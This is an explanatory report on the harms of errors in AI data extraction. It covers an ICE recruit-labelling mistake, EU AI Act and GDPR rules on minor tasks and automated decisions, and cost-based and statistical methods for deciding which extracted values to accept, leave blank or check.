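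ICE noticed the error in the autumn of 2025 and began reviewing new recruits' résumés by hand. One official said the agency would have to bring the affected recruits back to the academy. Both officials said that field offices give new officers further training before sending them out, and that the affected recruits had probably received it. The officials did not know how many recruits had missed the longer course or whether any of them had already made arrests.

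The label may have affected background checks as well as training. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that recruits with previous law enforcement experience had less rigorous checks, so someone the tool wrongly placed in that group might have received less scrutiny too. This is only a possibility, because the report doesn't connect the checks to the résumé tool.

ICE's later changes to its training went well beyond correcting this error. CBS News' *ICE mandates additional training for new hires after backlash* (2026) reports that the agency dropped a shortened process and required more instruction for people who had gone through it. In December 2026, a federal watchdog found that ICE had cut training for thousands of new officers, according to CBS News' *ICE weakened training requirements for new recruits as it ramped up hiring* (2026). AP's *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts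 to officer training, watchdog finds* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, had hired and trained officers too quickly. Officials had deliberately shortened training, so the tool is not to blame for every poorly prepared recruit.

### When a label triggers an action

In both cases the output with the greatest potential for harm was a category label. The false contract values were more conspicuous, but the munchable label put a contract forward for cancellation. At ICE, the label decided which course a recruit would take. Each label could be wrong in two directions, with very different costs:

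| | Contracts | Recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Label that triggers the action | Munchable | Experienced in law enforcement |
| Cost of applying it wrongly | Patients or staff may lose a service they need | A new officer misses the longer course |
| Cost of withholding it wrongly | The department keeps paying for an unnecessary service | An experienced officer takes unnecessary training |

Wrongly cancelling a service that protects patients, or giving too little training to a recruit who will carry a gun, is usually much worse than keeping an unneeded contract or training a recruit for longer than necessary. When the evidence is missing or ambiguous, it is therefore safer to keep the contract and give the recruit the longer course. The tool instead flagged the ceiling-lift contract for cancellation.

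A label is also harder to look up than a contract's value. USASpending lists what a maintenance contract costs, but no database records whether a hospital can safely do without it. A reviewer so needs to see the evidence for the label, such as the contract's description of the work or a recruit's previous employer and job title. If the résumé tool had displayed the sentence containing "officer", a reviewer could have seen that one applicant had been a compliance officer and another only hoped to join ICE.

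## How European law separates a minor task from a decision

The European Union's AI Act regulates an AI system according to its intended use, so the same extraction tool can be subject to almost no requirements in one office and many in another. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its use falls within the closed list in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement, migration, and essential services such as public benefits and credit. Sorting recruits by experience, as ICE did, would probably come under employment, but estimating the value of a supplier's contract would not.

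High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) will have to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Organisations that use the systems will also have duties.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) makes an exception for listed systems that do little to shape a decision. In the text given in the European Commission's *Article 6*, such a system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must meet at least one of four conditions:

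- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing a text.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or linking files.

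Extraction fits the first condition best. Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives three examples of a narrow procedural task: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates. The first example is close to a definition of information extraction.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets the conditions narrowly. For example, a system for visa applications can be exempt if it converts scans into text, puts documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates, but not if it also ranks or hides documents, or labels them "useful" or "less useful".

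A system that flags incomplete forms so that officials can return them to the applicant can be exempt too. Invented values could harm applicants here, even though the task is clerical. If a model invents a value for an empty box, the form looks complete, and the applicant loses the chance to supply what was missing.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. According to the European Commission, the evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement, so sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Employment Spotlight*, expects this rule to exclude a substantial proportion of the AI tools used in human resources from the exemption.

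Providers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies. They must document this assessment before they release the system, and they must register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### Years of experience in a job application

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job that requires five years of experience, and a tool extracts each applicant's years of experience into a database. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, so the high-risk duties apply to the tool unless it qualifies for the exemption.

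The case for exempting a minor task in hiring is that a clerk could do the same work, and a recruiter still decides whom to interview. According to the recital, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such tasks pose only limited risks, which do not increase when the tasks are used in a high-risk area. Without an exemption, a program that only moved dates from one file to another would face the same duties as one that ranked the applicants.

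The argument against treating this extraction as a minor task is that the recruiter may see only the extracted number. If the tool records two years of experience for someone who has seven, the recruiter can correct the mistake only by opening the application, and the low number gives them a reason not to open it.

The European Commission gives examples that cover several versions of this tool:

| What the tool does | Status in the draft guidelines |
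|---|---|
| Displays the applicant's employment history unaltered | May fall outside the listed uses altogether |
| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Produces a shortlist from criteria that recruiters set, such as years of experience | High-risk |
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk |

The second and third rows are hard to distinguish. A recruiter who searches the database for "at least five years" excludes the same applicants as one who enters that criterion into the shortlisting tool.

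Another part of the draft casts doubt on the database's exemption. It treats connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A component keeps its own exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed such an output. The database seems to fail that test when an extracted number determines who appears in a search. The draft's reasoning is also unclear, because it describes the database as a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks.

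Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applications give too few dates to work out the total. The tool invents a number for each, and 40 of the numbers are below five. A search for at least five years removes those 40 applicants, some of whom may be qualified. The other 60 appear in the results, where the recruiter can open their applications and notice the missing dates. A recruiter who checks only the results won't find the invented numbers that excluded applicants.

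Returning null would not solve the problem by itself. In a standard database, a search for values of at least five leaves out records with no value, so it would exclude all 100 applicants. The employer would have to list the applications with blank values separately and read them. The blank fields for the ceiling-lift contract led to a similar result.

Even a complete application may not state a total for years of experience that a tool could copy. Suppose someone worked half-time in one job from January 2014 to January 2020 and half-time in another from January 2018 to January 2022. Adding the two jobs gives ten years, counting calendar time gives eight, and converting to full-time work gives five. If the job required six years, the choice of method would decide whether this person qualified. To extract years of *relevant* experience, the tool must also judge how well each job matches the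 vacancy. The draft classifies assessing an applicant's experience against the job description as high-risk.

An employer cannot avoid the rules just by having a person approve the result. The European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list. It matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. This is sensible for a shortlist, because the person who approves it may never see the rejected applications.

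The provider of general-purpose extraction software may not have recruitment in mind. If the provider presents the software as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its purpose unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. An employer that turns a general tool into a screening system may also take on the duties of a provider.

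### When a score becomes a decision

Like the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, distinguishes preparing a decision from making one. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job can be such a decision.

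On 7 December 2023, in Case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends it to lenders as a score. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details, including the weight of each factor, as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

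The Court rejected that argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender usually could not give one.

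The same gap could arise with extracted values. Suppose a recruitment agency uses a model to extract years of experience and sends the numbers to an employer, whose program rejects everyone below five. The employer may not know how the model arrived at "two" for a particular applicant. By the Court's reasoning, the agency's number could count as the decision. The decision would then have to be necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. If the agency relied on a contract or consent, the applicant could ask for a person to intervene and contest the result, for example by pointing out that the number should be seven.

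This extension is plausible but unsettled. The Court ruled only on a credit score, which predicts the probability of repayment, whereas years of experience describe the past. That difference may not matter, because Article 22 covers automated processing in general, not only profiling. The Court also set no numerical threshold for drawing "strongly" on a value, so it is unclear at what point the extracted number would stop being decisive if an employer combined it with ten other fields or had a recruiter glance at each rejection.

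The judgment matters most when one organisation produces the value and another acts on it. If the employer runs the extraction itself and rejects applicants automatically, the rejection is already an automated decision, so there is no need to argue that the value was one too.

The AI Act classifies a system in advance, by the purpose its provider states, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what an organisation does with the result. A CV database could therefore qualify as a minor task under the AI Act and still lead to automated decisions under the GDPR.

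### Accuracy and an invented murder

Another GDPR rule applies even when nobody makes a decision. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccuracies, "having regard to the purposes" for which they use the data. A wrong graduation year may therefore need less attention in a mailing list for former students than in a system that screens job applicants.

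The digital-rights group noyb (2025) relied on this principle in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. A complaint about accuracy does not depend on whether a reader believed the statement, whereas that question was one of the obstacles in Mark Walters's defamation case in Georgia.

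According to Euronews (2025), noyb wants the authority to make OpenAI erase the false story and adjust its model to stop giving inaccurate answers. OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved with web search. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after an update, which noyb also linked to search. The change protects Holmen from the same answer for now, but it does not settle whether the earlier answer broke the law or whether the model would produce something similar without search. The authority does not seem to have published a decision by early December 2026.

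An invented value in extracted data should be easier to correct than the murder story. ChatGPT composed that story in response to a question, so deleting one answer would not necessarily prevent another like it. A database stores the value in a specific field, where the organisation can replace it with null. The organisation must also tell anyone who received the value about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Finding the error is harder, because a rejected applicant may not know that the database contains a number for years of experience, let alone a wrong one.

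### What applies now

The GDPR's rules are already in force, but most of the AI Act's high-risk duties are not. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management.

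The duties may not apply to some tools until much later. If a company puts a recruitment system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus left the four conditions in Article 6(3) and the profiling rule unchanged. It also kept the duty to register exempt systems, which the Commission had proposed to abolish, but removed two items from the registration form: a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, and the list of member states where it is available. The entry must still name the condition the provider relies on. A rejected applicant could therefore learn from the register that a provider claims its CV tool performs a "narrow procedural task", but not how the provider justified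 that claim. The provider must still keep its full assessment and give it to the authorities on request.

The European Commission's guidelines could narrow the exemption in practice, though they cannot change its wording. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. That version could settle whether a searchable CV database is exempt when recruiters use it to filter applicants, but it would not be binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

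## Deciding which values to accept, leave blank or check

European law requires more care when a value affects someone's job or credit, but an office with a thousand extracted values still has to decide which ones to check. It can do this by comparing costs.

### The cheapest of three options

Someone who receives a value from a model can accept it, replace it with a blank or check it against the source. The best choice depends on four numbers:

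- *q*, the probability that the value is right
- *w*, the cost of using a wrong value
- *b*, the cost of leaving the field blank
- *r*, the cost of a check that always finds an error

Accepting a wrong value causes a loss of *w*, and accepting a right one causes none. If the value is right with probability *q*, the expected loss from accepting it is (1 − *q*)*w*. Leaving the field blank has a loss of *b*, and checking the value has a loss of *r*. The best option is the one with the smallest of these three losses.

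Suppose *q* is 95%, a check costs $2 and a blank would cost too much to consider.

| Cost of a wrong value | Average cost of accepting | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.025 | Accept |
| $40 | $2 | Accept or check |
| $400 | $20 | Check |
| $10,000 | $500 | Check |

Checking saves money once *w* exceeds *r*/(1 − *q*), which is $40 here. Equivalently, accepting a value unchecked makes sense only if its probability of being correct is at least 1 − *r*/*w*, which is 99.98% for an error that costs $10,000. For an error that costs $0.50, a $2 check is never worthwhile, however unreliable the model is.

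Cheaper checks are worthwhile for less costly errors. For example, if a program can look up a publication date in Crossref for a tenth of a cent, checking is worthwhile once an error costs more than two cents.

Leaving a value blank is sometimes the cheapest option. In a reading list sorted by date, an undated article might go to the end, at a cost of perhaps $0.01. That is less than the expected cost of $0.025 for accepting a date that would cost $0.50 if wrong. This option requires a schema that permits null. The figure for *b* should also account for the chance that the source states no value, because a blank is then correct.

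The same reasoning applies to the model's blanks. In the Essen lymphoma registry, 3.2% of all blanks were wrong, compared with about 30% of blank dates. At $2 a check, rechecking every blank would be worthwhile only if an omission cost more than about $63, while rechecking only the blank dates would be worthwhile if an omission cost more than about $7. Searching a long file for a missing value probably costs more than $2, which would raise both thresholds.

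### Checks that miss errors, and errors that many records share

If a check finds only a share *d* of the errors, its average cost rises to *r* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*)*w*. Checking then has a lower average cost than accepting when *w* exceeds *r*/[*d*(1 − *q*)].

In one comparison of AI-written medical notes, clinicians may have overlooked three-quarters of the faulty ones. If a reviewer finds only a quarter of the errors, the boundary in the example rises from $40 to $160. If an error costs $10,000, each checked value still costs $377 on average, with $2 for the check and $375 for missed errors. Leaving the value blank would be better if that cost less than $377.

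A check is worth more when many records share the same error. Suppose 1,000 records come from the same template, so that misreading the template makes all of them wrong, and checking one record would reveal the problem. The check is worthwhile if 1,000 × (1 − *q*)*w* exceeds *r*. If *q* is 0.95 and each error costs $0.50, accepting all the records costs $25 on average, so a $2 check is worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile for a single record, because accepting one costs $0.025 on average.

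The average loss is $25 whether the errors are shared or independent. Independent errors would make about 50 records wrong and keep the loss close to $25, whereas a shared error would mean a 95% chance of no loss and a 5% chance of losing $500. A reviewer with limited time should therefore check one record from each template or supplier before checking many from the same one. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, opening a few of the 1,100 contracts valued at $34 million each would have been enough to cast doubt on the rest.

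### Chow's reject option

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. Chow allowed the machine to reject an input instead of classifying it. According to Hellman and Raviv's summary of his result in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), the machine should reject an input when the probability of its best answer falls below a threshold, which depends on how serious an error is relative to a rejection.

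For extraction, a rejection costs *b* or *r*, whichever is smaller. The same logic applies to the test questions on which Kalai and colleagues gave 75% of the credit for abstaining, since guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

Franc and colleagues point out that the two costs may be in different units. A hospital, for example, may struggle to compare a false diagnosis with ten minutes of a nurse's time. It can instead set a limit on errors, using two measures: coverage, the share of values it accepts without review, and selective risk, the error rate among those values.

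An organisation could aim for the lowest total cost, the highest coverage within a limit on selective risk, or the lowest selective risk at a given coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that it can achieve any of these aims by ranking the values by expected loss and accepting those below a cut-off, which depends on the aim.

A system that only limits selective risk can accept values that the cost rule would send for checking. Suppose 90 values each have a 5% chance of being wrong and ten each have a 50% chance. The average chance of error is 9.5%, so accepting all 100 satisfies a 10% limit. But if an error costs $10 and a check costs $2, accepting one of the ten risky values costs $5 on average, and checking it would save $3.

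### Finding a trustworthy probability

The rule works only if *q* is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the example above, if *q* is really 80% instead of 95%, checking is worthwhile once an error costs more than $10, rather than $40.

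The right *q* also depends on how many documents lack the value. With 10% of the pages lacking a date, a $2 check of a date returned by the date-inventing model in the first section would save money only if an error cost more than about $360. That threshold would fall to about $6 if 90% of the pages lacked a date.

Token probabilities are one possible source for *q*. A developer could treat a value as suspect if the model gave any of its tokens a low probability. Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, tried this on Argentine court rulings about traffic accidents, from which models extracted disability percentages and compensation amounts. They found no threshold that separated right extractions from wrong ones, because some right answers contained a very improbable token and some wrong answers contained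 none.

The test covered only 30 rulings and used models that are now old, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work today. But caution is warranted more generally, because a token's probability reflects how likely the model is to write it next, and an amount can be likely even if it comes from another case that the judge cited. Constrained decoding can also inflate the probability, as it did for "frustrated" in the support-ticket example.

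Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, on public collections of invoices and advertising orders. They measured AUROC, the chance that a right value gets a higher score than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence was between 0.55 and 0.74 for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

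Asking each model five times and measuring how often its answers agreed worked no better, at 0.54 to 0.73. This method misses mistakes that a model makes every time, such as always taking the wrong date from an invoice, because the answers still agree.

### Limiting errors on shop receipts

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, studied how to use such signals to set a limit on errors. The main extractor was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which read each document's text but did not see its image.

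| Documents | Returned values | Correct | Found in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 receipts (CORD) | 13,859 | 49.0% | 60.7% |
| 175 forms (FUNSD) | 1,999 | 67.6% | 82.5% |
| 42 German forms (XFUND-de) | 523 | 77.1% | 77.4% |

The 49.0% for receipts is probably too low. People rechecked a sample and found that 21% of the values the scoring program had marked wrong were right. If that rate holds throughout, the true figure is about 60%.

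On the receipts, Sonnet 5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.845, well above the scores of the models that Jin and colleagues tested. On the same task, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.684 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.610. A developer therefore can't assume that confidence scores that work for one model will work for another.

Grounding also helped. Values that a program could locate on the receipt were correct 35 percentage points more often than the others (about 63% against 28%). A match is weaker evidence when the value is short, because a value like "2" may appear in several places on a receipt. Gurram therefore divided the score for a match by the number of equally good matches.

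The practical version of the method works as follows:

1. On one set of labelled receipts, a program learns to combine stated confidence, grounding and other signals into a single score.
2. On a second set, it finds the lowest cut-off at which (1 + errors)/(1 + accepted values) is no more than 10%.
3. It accepts new values that score above the cut-off and sends the rest to a person.

Gurram repeated this 40 times with different random splits of the receipts. Average coverage was 31.8% and average selective risk was 9.6%. Out of every 1,000 values, the program accepted 318, of which about 31 were wrong. It sent the other 682 to a person, and about 200 of those were right.

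At $2 a check, accepting the 318 values instead of checking them saves $636. About 31 of them are wrong, so accepting them saves money overall only if an error costs less than about $21. A 10% error limit could suit a personal spending tracker but would be far too loose for tax records.

#### How the limit can fail

The method has three weaknesses, and Gurram measured each one.

Errors cluster within documents. If a receipt is badly printed, several of its values are likely to be wrong, so 1,000 values from a few receipts provide less evidence than 1,000 from separate receipts. In these collections, 1,000 values provided only as much evidence as about 400 to 550 independent ones. Ignoring this clustering raised the average error rate only slightly, to 10.5%, but the rate exceeded the limit in half of the trials.

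Using the same labelled receipts to learn the score and set the cut-off caused a bigger problem. Coverage rose to 41.6%, but selective risk was 12.7% and exceeded the limit in 95% of trials. Using separate receipts for the two steps reduced coverage to 26.6% and selective risk to 9.2%.

Tied scores can make it impossible to accept any values. A software fault left one signal at zero for every receipt, so many values had identical scores. A cut-off must accept all tied values or none, and the smallest group it could accept had 245 values and an error rate of 11.4%. Gurram confirmed the cause by setting the same signal to zero in intact data, which reduced coverage under a strict guarantee from 3.0% to 0.1%.

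#### What each guarantee promises

Stronger guarantees left more work for people. All the versions below aimed for a limit of 10% on the receipts:

| What the method guarantees | Coverage | Selective risk | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit holds on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| The limit holds with 90% confidence, if errors are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, with a correction for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
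| The limit holds with 90% confidence, if only the documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

An office that uses the version in the top row has almost an even chance of exceeding the limit, because the guarantee applies to the average over many offices. The version in the bottom row makes the most realistic assumption, but it accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 trials. It also limits a slightly different quantity, the average error rate per document. The top row used a better scoring method than the others, so the drop in coverage is not entirely due to the stronger guarantees.

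All four guarantees assume that new documents resemble the labelled ones. If a shop redesigns its receipts, or an office uses a cut-off set on receipts to process invoices, the guarantees no longer apply.

A human audit of 149 accepted values found two errors (1.3%), well below the 10% limit. The margin was this wide partly because the program had set its cut-off using labels that counted some correct values as wrong. An office with more accurate labels should not expect the same margin.

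### Checking a value against its source

Grounding can also serve as a check in its own right. Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *SafePassage*, describe a method with three steps:

1. The model returns each value together with a passage copied from the document as evidence.
2. A program looks for the passage in the document and rejects the value if less than 60% of the text matches.
3. A second model reads the matching text and judges whether it supports the value.

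The search has to allow for differences because models do not always copy text exactly. OpenAI's o4-mini altered about 5% of its passages and Meta's Llama 4 Scout altered 42%, often by correcting spelling or removing stray spaces. The second model is given the document's own wording, so it can still detect a digit that the first model changed.

Barrow and colleagues tested the method on Canadian refugee decisions, using 1,500 extracted values that people had labelled. They compared several models for the third step:

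| Model that judges the evidence | Unsupported values it flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1, a general hallucination detector | 23.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Small model trained on 500 human labels | 72.4% | 95.0% |
| Small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, then on 500 human labels | 85.7% | 92.8% |

The 500 human labels took about two hours to make. The small model then cost about 1/2,000 as much per value as GPT-4.1, which cost $0.002 per value. At these prices, an automatic check is worthwhile for almost any use, but human checks are still needed where errors are expensive. In the running example with a $10,000 error, the best version misses 14.3% of errors. Those missed errors would cost about $72 per value on average, so a $2 human check would still save money.

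#### A real passage, but the wrong field

A genuine passage may not support the value, as with "APPROVES" on the Medi-Cal statement. In the refugee decisions, one model cited the words "date(s) of hearing" as evidence that a hearing was private. The instructions for the second model include an invented example of a harder case, in which Joe Burrow is extracted as the judge from the passage "the claimant joe burrow". The passage contains the right name but identifies him as the claimant.

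Jin and colleagues give a similar example from an advertising order. Gemini returned 6 August 2020 as the issue date, with a stated confidence of 99.5%, but that was the print date in the footer. The order's issue date was 21 July.

Such errors can be very common. On real invoices, Jin and colleagues found 85.4% of Qwen's values on the page, but only 51.7% were correct. Even if every correct value was on the page, at least a third of all values were on the page but wrong for their field. *RealDocBench* (2026) warns that a system can do well on earlier benchmarks and still put the wrong number in a field when the page has a grid of columns or a block of checkboxes.

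To catch these errors, Jin and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence:

- **Legibility.** The program checks how clear the print is and whether separate text-recognition software reads the same value.
- **Position.** It finds earlier documents with a similar layout and checks whether the value is where that field usually appears.
- **Consistency.** It checks formats and sums, such as whether the net amount plus tax equals the total, and whether a second model returns the same value.

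The combined score had an AUROC of 0.91 to nearly 1. It gave the date in the footer a probability of 8.3% and the correct date 94.3%. Position contributed the most to the score, which is a weakness because position helps little when the program has never seen a similar layout. Jin and colleagues consider this a mild problem for a bank, which receives the same forms repeatedly. It would matter more for web pages or letters from thousands of different senders.

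### One system for every use, or separate validation

A company could use the same extraction system for all its work and change only the cut-off, or it could validate the system separately for each use where errors have serious consequences.

The proof by Franc and colleagues supports sharing. If a system ranks values correctly by their risk of error, a cautious user and a relaxed one need only different cut-offs. Jin and colleagues show that this can work in practice. Their system accepted these shares of the values under three limits on selective risk:

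| Documents | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Artificial invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Advertising orders | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

Gurram's results also offer some support, since the practical method kept average selective risk within limits of 5% and 10% for Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-14B with the same settings. Dividing the data can also waste labels. On the FUNSD forms, a single cut-off gave 28.0% coverage under a strict guarantee, while separate cut-offs for strongly and weakly grounded values gave 14.9%.

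But in both studies the program learned from labelled examples of the same kind of document, and in Gurram's tests it also set a new cut-off for each model. So the evidence supports reusing a method, but not applying an old cut-off to new material. The strict guarantees also carried over poorly. With Haiku and Qwen, the program could meet them only by accepting at most 0.5% of the values on receipts.

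A more basic reason to validate each use separately is that the same value may be an error in one use but not in another. The date given to the 1 January article, for example, can be right for a yearly count but wrong for deciding who published first. Jin and colleagues treat two dates as the same if they share at least two numerical parts, so a date with the wrong month can count as correct. That may be good enough for sorting invoices by year, but someone who pays invoices needs the right month. Changing the cut-off would not help, because the system learned from labels based on the looser rule.

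When errors are expensive, it also takes far more evidence to show that values can be accepted without checking. If each error costs $10,000, the strictest limit that Jin and colleagues report, a 5% error rate, would cost an average of $500 per accepted value. A $2 check would be worth paying for unless the error rate was below 0.02%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, someone would have to check about 15,000 accepted values and find no errors, or about 30,000 if errors cluster as they did on the receipts. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes only about 60 independent values with no errors.

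It therefore makes sense to share the extraction software and scoring method, but to test the cut-off separately for each use where errors are costly, on that use's documents and with its definition of an error. For the most expensive errors, even this testing may not be worthwhile, because an office that handles fewer than 15,000 such values would spend less by checking them all than by proving that it could safely stop checking.
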